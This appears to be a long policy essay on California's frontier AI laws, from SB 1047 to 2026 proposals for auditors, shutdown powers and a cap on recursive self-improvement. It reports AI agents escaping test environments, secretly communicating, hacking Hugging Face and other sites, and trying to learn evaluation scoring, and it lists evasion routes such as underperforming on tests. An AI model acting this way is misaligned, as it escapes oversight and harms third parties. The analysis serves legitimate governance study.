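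A comment on *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post from the 2024 campaign, also offers some anecdotal support. The commenter, who had worked in similar political offices, wrote that most people don't care enough to get in touch, so a flood of messages on one issue "means something". Unlike current staff answering a survey, the commenter no longer had an office to defend, but was also encouraging people to contact their legislators.

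The case for organising is weaker than the case for calling. If someone hosts a potluck, one of Ben AI Safety's suggestions, and 30 guests each call both of their legislators, the 60 added calls have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the difference on the two-point guess. That may still be worth an evening to someone who thinks the law would noticeably reduce the risk of extinction, but a committed organiser has other options. Dickens doubts that messaging is the best political intervention, and someone who had done both messaging and lobbying told him that lobbying is better under certain conditions. The null results for lobbying in Camp and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out, because their lobbyists contacted legislators only once or twice, and lobbyists generally say that their influence comes from long relationships.

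## California's frontier AI laws, 2024 to September 2026

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, already contained much of what the callers now want. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, was trying to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train, as Brice explains in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024).

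Before training such a model, a company would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the company would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also notes that the bill would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee development.

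The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have banned companies from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm". It would also have banned them from using such a model themselves, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following the rules.

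The tech industry lobbied intensely against the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones may be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored what a model was used for, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks.

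The point about small models is a reason to cover more of them. It is hard to see how also leaving out the large ones would make anyone safer. Newsom's better argument was that the state didn't know enough yet. He wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

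He did not object to the shutdown requirement or the audits, so his later interest in both is less of a reversal than it looks. However, he could have had both in place two years earlier.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice in the same month as the veto. The Governor of California (2025) released their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the following June. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the experts recommended protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report harmful events and having third parties help verify companies' safety claims.

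Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned the first two recommendations into law but did little about the third. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and presented it as building on the experts' report (Governor of California, 2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous calendar year.

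The law still selects models by size, which was Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may need their own law in the future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk and how it keeps unreleased models from being stolen. It must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as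 giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

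However, the company largely writes its own rules. If it breaks them, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of incident:

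- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

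The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of these incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. An engineer who notices a danger but has no responsibility for safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

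SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban, shutdown requirement or compulsory audits. A company that finds a serious risk in its own model can legally release the model unless the company's own framework forbids it.

### The first year of SB 53 and the incidents of 2026

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

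*Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) describes several such incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites. Newsom later said that some of the hacking had gone undetected for months, and that people had apparently tried to use AI products to create bioweapons.

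SB 53 is meant to warn the state about loss of control, but it isn't clear that it would require a developer to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. If nobody is hurt and the damage is well under a billion dollars, the only reportable category that might apply is a model deceiving its developer. Agents that hid their communications from OpenAI could fit that description, but only if their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also argue that the exception for evaluations applies, although a test of hacking ability is presumably not designed to elicit deception.

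SB 1047 might not have done much better. Its ban exempted reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI's agents were supposed to be doing. Its shutdown requirement would have helped more, but only if someone had noticed the attack in time.

The public has no official count of the incidents that companies reported in the first year. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start producing its anonymised annual summaries until 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are reporting too little or the definition of an incident leaves them with little to report.

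In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a study of how California should put SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that once-hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" in the year after the law passed. Models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and the study expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

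According to the study, SB 53 is valuable mainly as a source of evidence. AI changes so quickly that legislating too early may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting leaves the public unprotected. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. The state is then supposed to check those disclosures.

After a year, California was trusting AI developers much more than it was verifying their claims. The study treats some basic matters, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information, as choices California makes at the start of implementation. It also says the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and respond to the new problems RSI could bring. One of the study's writers has since joined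 the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so both now have a stake in the outcome. But none of these gaps makes either employer look good, so I see no sign of bias in the list.

By September the politics had changed too. Kuang reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. President Trump said the calls for a slowdown were a "conspiracy", which left little prospect of federal rules. Newsom, who had asked for evidence of risk in his veto message and said that California might need to act alone, now had much stronger evidence and a much stronger reason for the state to act alone.

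### Two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to fill the gap in verification, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state certify organisations that assess AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write rules by 1 January 2028 for certifying independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown the agency its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest and whether they are free from control by the companies they assess. It also needs a procedure for suspending an IVO, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

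An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it is assessing, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It could still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again, a familiar worry about financial auditors. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing one client could hurt an IVO badly.

The bigger limitation is that SB 813 explicitly lets developers operate in California without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Companies may still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

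Illinois's frontier AI law requires independent audits from 1 January 2028 but is otherwise similar to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The large developers operate nationwide, so they may well have to pay for outside audits whatever California does.

At the time of a July hearing, SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law instead gives the commission's work to an existing agency. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it accepted the final one 37 to 0. Calls could hardly have changed that last vote, so a campaign that cared about the commission would have had to reach legislators while they were still amending the bill.

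AB 1405 also became less strict as it moved through the legislature. Earlier drafts, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have opened the register by January 2027 and barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law gives the state until 1 January 2029 to open the register, and bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are taking part in its audit.

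Some of the rules that survived are fairly strict. Auditors may not check their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in the same subject at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Each audit report must describe what the auditor could not examine, including any material gaps in access. This could matter a lot for frontier AI because companies may be reluctant to show outsiders their unreleased models. Auditors must keep their records for at least 10 years. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law.

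Those are audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires frontier developers to have such controls, but not to have anyone audit them. By mid-September, California had planned in some detail who could inspect its AI companies, but had not required the companies to allow inspections.

### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* to speed them up and to find out what else the state could do. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its rules for certifying IVOs, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and until 1 December 2027 to set up the auditor register, 13 months before its original deadline. Registration still becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029.

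Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January. A governor can generally change a predecessor's executive orders, so the faster timetable depends on whether Becerra keeps it. If he drops it, the agency will have until 2028 and 2029, the deadlines the Legislature originally set.

The order also told the agency to send Newsom's office recommendations by 16 November on changing the state's AI safety laws. It had to consult national experts and address whether the changes were technically feasible and likely to work. Newsom listed four ideas:

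1. Large frontier developers would have to let IVOs work on site and carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
2. The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file would need independent verification, to standards that an IVO considers adequate.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would check on an ongoing basis that it worked.
4. Critical safety incidents would include a range of loss-of-control incidents, covering those that large developers had recently reported.

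The last of these suggests that Newsom also doubted whether SB 53 covered the summer's break-ins. It is probably the easiest to enact, because it changes a definition in an existing law and needs no new institution.

The other three depend on IVOs, and California will have none until the agency has written its rules and approved the first applicants. If the agency uses all the time the order allows, it will publish the rules on 1 May 2027, the day the call campaign is due to end. A law requiring verifiers inside AI companies could pass before then, but there might be nobody certified to do the job.

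The table compares these ideas with the two earlier bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Ideas in the September 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk | Illegal | Legal, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments | Not mentioned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not compulsory | Compulsory, with continuing outside checks |
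| Outside scrutiny | Yearly audit | Voluntary, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | IVOs on site, plus verification of safety filings |

On audits and shutdown, Newsom was now considering stronger measures than those he had vetoed. An on-site verifier can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year, and a shutdown switch that someone tests regularly is more useful than one that is only documented. But the order doesn't say who would decide when to use the switch. If only the company can, it may hesitate to turn off a profitable model when the state most wants it to.

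Five days later, Newsom announced the four experts who would advise on the recommendations, with less than eight weeks to do it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. They know a great deal about governance, but whether a kill switch can work is largely an engineering problem. The governor's office said they would also talk to leading technical researchers.

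Newsom was also considering faster action. Kuang reports that he had raised the possibility of a special session that week, and that the recommendations could form its basis.

Newsom asked for recommendations on "at least" the four ideas, which left the agency free to add others. A cap on RSI was not among the four, so the power to impose one must have entered the discussion during the two months before he released the agency's answers.

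## The recommendations of 18 November 2026

In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the Government Operations Agency recommended all four ideas from Newsom's September order and some bigger ones. It wants the state to set minimum safety standards, to be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and to know how much of each company's AI research is done by AI. It also wants the state to have the power to cap RSI, but does not recommend a cap yet. The report is advisory, so AI companies will have no new duties under it until the Legislature turns some of it into law.

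According to the Governor of California, the agency developed the report and consulted the four advisers (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich) and the Office of Emergency Services. CalMatters was therefore not quite right to describe the recommendations as coming from a panel of experts, and the advisers may not all agree with every proposal. The agency also has a stake in the result, because SB 813 put it in charge of certifying IVOs and the report would make their work compulsory.

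Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) quotes two of the advisers. Nelson accused big technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk". Reich said there is "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches" at a frontier developer than of its models. He has a point, because a health inspector can enter and close the cafeteria, whereas under SB 53 California officials mostly read what developers write about themselves.

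The table sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | What companies would do | When | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards | Meet the state's minimum safety rules | Throughout training, development and deployment | Independent verifiers |
| Continuing verification | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Throughout training, development and deployment | The state, by certifying the evaluators |
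| Shutdown protocols | Prepare a way to contain and shut down their models | In advance, and at once if the state orders a shutdown | Independent verifiers |
| Wider incident reporting | Report more kinds of incident | After each incident | The state |
| Transparency about automated AI R&D | Disclose how far AI is building their AI | At intervals the law would set | Independent verifiers, as their first priority |
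| Cap on RSI | Stay within a limit | Only if the state uses its standby power | The state |

*What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of reactions to the report, includes only positive ones. But several of the people in it work on AI law or auditing, and the details they picked out are more useful than their praise.

### State standards and who must meet them

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework. The agency wants the state to set minimum safety requirements that a developer can't weaken by rewriting its framework.

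The obvious objection is that officials know less than the companies and may write rules that are soon out of date. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, describes the proposal as a state *authority* to create minimum standards, which suggests that the Legislature would leave the details to an agency. That would partly answer the objection, because an agency can amend its rules without a new law, but the agency wouldn't necessarily be quick. The Legislature gave the Government Operations Agency almost 16 months to write the rules for certifying IVOs, and deciding who is a competent auditor is surely easier than deciding how safe a frontier model has to be.

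Much also depends on whether the state's standard requires a process, such as testing every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or a result, such as not releasing a model that gives more than a certain amount of help. Verifiers can check a process fairly easily, but a company could follow it and still release a dangerous model. Requiring a result is closer to the ban in SB 1047, and it needs tests good enough to support a legal decision.

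The governor's office says the standards are for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that includes a two-person company selling a homework chatbot. The agency may intend two tiers, with a few basic rules for everyone and heavier duties for the largest developers, since it also proposes to change which developers count as large.

SB 53 treats a company as a large frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that raises $4 billion, spends it on training and research, and sells nothing would have no revenue, so most of the law wouldn't apply to it. Such a company might be more worrying than one with a popular product, because outsiders would see little of what it was building. The agency wants heavy spending on AI R&D to be enough by itself to qualify a company as a large frontier developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing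 of frontier AI, agrees.

This closes a gap, but spending is easier to disguise than revenue. A company could get free computing power from an investor and record much less R&D spending than a rival that pays for the same chips. It could also move research to a sister company. SB 53 already adds up revenue across affiliates, so a new bill could do the same for spending and count donated computing power at its market price.

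The spending test does less to address SB 53's other threshold, the $10^{26}$ computing operations that make a model a frontier model. If AI researchers find a training method ten times as efficient, a company could build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations. Automated AI R&D could therefore lead to dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions may be too slow to catch this if AI is doing the research.

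### Verifiers inside the companies

Woodside lists "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the proposals. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work on site at a company, with continuing access to its models and staff.

Continuing access is valuable because much of the risk comes before release. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. While training was still under way, an embedded auditor could test a checkpoint, find that the model had become much better at hacking, and ask what the company planned to do about it. An annual auditor would probably find out after the company had been using the finished model for months. Continuing access matters even more for RSI, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released.

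Whether the auditors can stay independent is much less certain. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), finds it encouraging that the agency explicitly leaves the Legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. The agency is at least honest about this, but it leaves one of the most important choices to the stage at which companies can lobby hardest.

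If the law doesn't specify who chooses and pays the auditors, companies will presumably do both, since SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses. That would be close to current practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. California could similarly charge developers a fee, pool the money and assign the auditors itself. An auditor would then have no reason to please a company in the hope of being hired again.

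Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a weaker separation in a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A federal body would license IVOs, but each developer would hire its own. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does less to stop competent ones from being lenient with the developers that hire them.

Having officials do the evaluations wouldn't guarantee independence either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal centre for AI standards, which is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to the White House. A governor could put the same pressure on a state evaluator, whether to keep a large employer happy or to look tough on one.

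The agency's state standards should help a little here. Newsom's order described verifying companies' filings to standards that an IVO considers adequate, which would let a company shop around for an IVO with low standards. If the state sets the standards, a company gains from shopping around only to the extent that some auditors check less carefully than others.

Embedded auditors also get to know the people they are checking, and may hope to work with them. AB 1405 bars auditors from taking a job with a company while auditing it. In a continuing audit, this rule would cover the auditor's whole posting, but the auditor could still join the company within days of resigning. The Legislature could require a gap of a year or two, as earlier drafts of AB 1405 did, though this would deter some good applicants.

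Those applicants will be in demand. News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. By the time California has a law, the companies may already have auditors they chose themselves on site, and will probably ask the state to certify them.

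Companies can fairly object that each person with access to a model's weights could leak them, and that an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another. But auditors rarely need a copy of the weights. They can do most of their work by running the model on the company's own machines, reading the logs and questioning staff.

### Shutting a model down

Newsom's order called for a kill switch but did not specify who could use it. The agency recommended that companies be required to develop protocols for containing and shutting down their models, that someone verify the protocols, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bullock had expected this part to be "kind of silly", but found that the agency had useful ideas about how such an authority should work.

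A large model runs as many copies at once, on thousands of chips and often in several data centres, so a "kill switch" has to be more than a single button. To stop the model, a company has to block new requests, end the tasks that agents are carrying out, cancel the passwords and keys that let them into other systems, and halt any training that uses the model. If an agent has started an ordinary program on somebody else's computer, that program will keep running after the model has stopped. A useful protocol would cover each of these steps, and a verifier could time a drill instead of just reading the plan.

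Copied weights are harder. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model with their own software, and nothing in California's order will reach them. How bad this is depends on where the copy is:

- A cloud provider that hosts the model for the developer can stop it, and the developer can insist on this in the contract. The law could also bind the provider directly.
- A thief won't obey an order. Encryption helps if the thief gets only the encrypted file, but not if the thief also gets the key or copies the weights while a chip is using them.
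- If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them. The state would have to act before publication.

The best reply is that a shutdown order would never be enough on its own. AVERI says the proposed standards cover security as well as safety, and good security would keep the number of stray copies low. Running a frontier model at scale also takes a lot of expensive hardware, so most thieves couldn't do as much with it as the developer can. The order would work well when a company's own agents misbehave on computers the company controls, which is the case that has worried California this year.

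Even then, someone has to decide that there is an emergency. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, take the power to be for use when catastrophe is imminent. The attack on Hugging Face in July probably wouldn't have met that bar, because nobody's life was in danger, though a quick order would have been useful if anyone in Sacramento had known about the attack. A lower bar would let the state act on attacks like that one, but it would also let a nervous official respond to a false alarm by switching off a model that hospitals and businesses were using.

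Woodside says the agency also wants the state to be able to require corrective action. This may be the more useful power, because officials will be less afraid to use it. They could make a company cut a model off from the internet or go back to the previous version, without shutting everything down.

### Wider incident reporting

An emergency power is of little use if the state learns of emergencies two weeks late. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and its definition of these may not have covered the summer's break-ins. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes a similar point about state laws in general and adds that the European rules, which appear stronger as written, also have important limits. It gives two more cases that show the danger of underreporting, one involving the software package distributor RubyGems in May 2026 and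 the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both became known only later.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies decide how, when and what to report after a breakout. The agency would remove some of that discretion by requiring companies to report more incidents, as Newsom had asked. Bullock found the result very close to what he would have recommended, but warned that much depends on the wording of the law.

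He is right about the wording. If failed attempts to escape a testing environment count as incidents, a developer running thousands of agents might have to file reports all day, and the Office of Emergency Services would struggle to find the serious ones. But the state would lose its early warnings if only successful escapes counted. The law also needs to define a single incident, because the forbidden communication among about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July could be one incident or 1,200. A sensible rule might require immediate reports of successful escapes and a regular count of failed attempts.

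No definition of an incident can make a company report one it doesn't notice, such as the hacking this year that went undetected for months. An embedded auditor who can search the company's logs might find such incidents, so the reporting proposal is much stronger when combined with the verification proposal.

### Measuring automated AI R&D

The agency also wants transparency about automated AI R&D and RSI, and AVERI says monitoring steps towards RSI should be the IVOs' first priority. Companies publish some evidence voluntarily, but they choose what to measure. Hashim and colleagues say that one report suggested AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development of AI, and that OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence in the week of the agency's report.

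A natural thing to ask for is the share of R&D work that AI does. Unfortunately, this says surprisingly little about how fast research is going. Suppose people used to do all the work, and AI now does a share $a$ of it, $k$ times as fast. If people do the rest at their old speed, and the two parts can't overlap, research goes faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is twice as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast |
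|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Two companies could both truthfully report 80% even if one was moving more than twice as fast as the other. If AI is very fast, the last increases matter most. Going from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the pace, and going from 95% to 100% increases it by almost 50%. The formula is crude because it ignores the computing power that experiments need, which would hold back the fastest cases in particular.

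The share is also hard to define. AI might write 95% of the code while people choose every experiment. It might run a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, which would increase its share of the work without producing much. A company can choose the measure that suits it, counting hours of human supervision to look harmless or lines of code to impress investors.

An auditor on site could measure automation better than this. The auditor could choose a random half of a batch of research tasks, have staff do those without AI, and compare the times. This would take up some of the company's time, and it would get harder as staff forgot how to work without AI. The auditor could also use the computer logs, which record what runs on which chips, to work out how much computing power goes to research that AI agents started themselves. Neither method gives a complete measure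 of automation, but a state that saw both results every month would have a good chance of noticing a sudden change.

Under SB 53, companies normally submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. If a company could build a successor to its model in six weeks, two generations could pass between one summary and the next.

### The cap on recursive self-improvement

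The agency proposes a standby authority that the state could use once automated AI R&D creates a material risk of catastrophe, as AI Special Session explains. The report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." This is more cautious than Ben AI Safety's post, which says that the recommendations would "cap RSI", and Bullock's joke that he hadn't expected to find California banning RSI on page six.

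Even if the Legislature passed every recommendation as written, there would initially be no limit on RSI. Officials would have to decide separately to impose a cap, and they might be under heavy pressure not to. The campaign's first premise is that the recommendations are strong enough to delay superintelligence meaningfully. For the cap, the premise should be that the recommendations would allow officials to delay it.

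AI Special Session objects that AI moves faster than government, so it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. It wants lawmakers to impose a cap at once. This is a strong objection. The state wouldn't have to wait for anyone to get hurt, because the proposed trigger is a risk and not a disaster, but it would still have to notice the risk in time, agree that it was material and write a workable limit, possibly within weeks. The state could at least use the cap earlier than the shutdown power, which seems to require an imminent catastrophe and not just a material risk of one.

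There is also a decent argument for waiting. Nobody has much experience measuring automated AI R&D, so a cap set today would be more or less a guess. If it was too loose, it would do nothing and companies could cite it as proof that they were already under control, while a cap that was too tight would stop useful work, including AI's help with safety research. A few months of good data would lead to a better cap. The agency's approach makes sense if California has those months and uses them to collect the data. The state could also shorten the delay by writing the cap in advance, so that officials would only have to bring it into force.

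"Material risk of catastrophe" will need a definition. The Legislature might borrow SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That is far short of human extinction, so the state could act on much more ordinary dangers than superintelligence. "Material" is vaguer than "catastrophe". Someone who considers a 1 in 1,000 chance per year material would probably have imposed a cap already, while someone who requires 1 in 10 might never impose one, partly because nobody can estimate such chances well enough to prove that the risk is that high.

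It is also unclear whether the cap would limit only RSI in the governor's narrow sense or automated AI R&D in general, as AI Special Session describes it. Other people who want to slow AI down have suggested different targets. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a certain level of capability are developed. Hashim and colleagues mention limiting the percentage of computing power that goes to R&D. Each target has a weakness that a company could exploit.

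| What the cap could limit | What makes it attractive | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a successor without human input | It targets the governor's main worry | Have a person approve everything without reading it |
| The share of R&D work that AI does | It covers research that is only partly automated | Count the work in a flattering way |
| Computing power for R&D | Companies already keep logs of it | Use better algorithms, or call the research something else |
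| The capability of new models | It targets the danger itself | Train models that do worse in tests than in real use |

The first row is the weakest. One employee clicking "approve" all day could count as human input, which would let the company claim it had no RSI. A limit on computing power is probably the easiest to enforce, but if the limit were a percentage, a company could double the computing power it used for research by doubling its stock of chips. A fixed amount avoids this, though better algorithms would still let the company do more with the same computing power. The strongest design would probably combine a fixed amount of computing power with capability tests run by an auditor, so that a company would have to cheat on both.

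### A company whose AI builds its models

Suppose the Legislature has enacted all of this, and a company with $4 billion in R&D spending and $150 million in revenue reports that AI now does 80% of its model development.

Under SB 53 alone, most of the law does not apply to the company because its revenue is too low. Under the agency's spending test, it would become a large frontier developer if the Legislature set the spending threshold below $4 billion and the company trained a model above the computing threshold. It would then have to meet the state's baseline standards. If the state had written them by then, those standards might include rules for AI systems that do research, such as keeping them away from the tools that monitor them.

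The embedded auditor's first job is to find out what the 80% means. If it is a share of working hours, and the AI works about ten times as fast as the staff did, then by the formula above research is moving up to 3.6 times as fast as before. The auditor might also learn that people still approve each new training run, but take four minutes on average and haven't rejected any of the last 200. The agency's transparency proposal should get these facts to the state, and the law determines how soon they arrive and whether the public sees any of them.

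Automating research isn't in itself an incident, so the reporting rules don't apply to the company yet. They would apply if the auditor found, for example, that research agents had started an unauthorised training run and hidden it from staff. Whether the same run would count if the agents hadn't tried to hide it depends on how the rules are worded.

The company also needs a verified protocol for shutting down the models that do its research. This is difficult because those models may be helping to maintain the computers it would use to shut them down. A verifier should ask for a drill in which people shut everything down without AI's help. The state couldn't order a real shutdown because of the 80% alone, since fast research isn't an emergency. If the auditor had found other problems, the state could order the company to correct them, for instance by having its staff review training runs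 properly.

The remaining measure, the cap, depends on what the law covers. If the law uses the governor's definition of RSI, the company can point to its four-minute approvals and say that people are still involved. If it covers automated AI R&D in general, the company is clearly doing that, and the state has to decide whether it creates a material risk of catastrophe. The auditor's evidence would help, but a speed of 3.6 doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe, and the company would produce experts to say that its models were well behaved. Until officials had made that decision and set a limit, the company could legally let its AI do 90%, then 95%, of the work, as long as it kept meeting the standards and telling the state about it.

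## The May 2027 deadline and whether a cap would delay superintelligence

Ben AI Safety took May 2027 from a forecast that the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that TED AI will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

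Given those odds, May 2027 is probably too early to be a median. Anyone who gives TED AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 must have a median in 2028 or later, and someone who gives it 65% probably has a median in the second half of 2027. Ben AI Safety calls May 2027 the earliest reasonable date, which is closer, but TED AI could well come sooner. If the daily chance of its arrival rises in a straight line from zero on 10 November 2026 to the end of 2027, about 17% of the pre-2028 probability falls before 1 May 2027, which gives TED AI a 6% to 11% chance of arriving by then. A steeper rise would lower that chance. Superintelligence is less likely than TED AI to arrive so soon, so "almost certainly not" may still be about right for superintelligence.

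The campaign is also too confident about its later date, May 2028. The forecast leaves a 35% to 65% chance that TED AI arrives in 2028 or later, and much of that probability must fall after May.

Most of the modelling is about an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. For superintelligence, they cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that predicts it in about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without faster growth in computing power.

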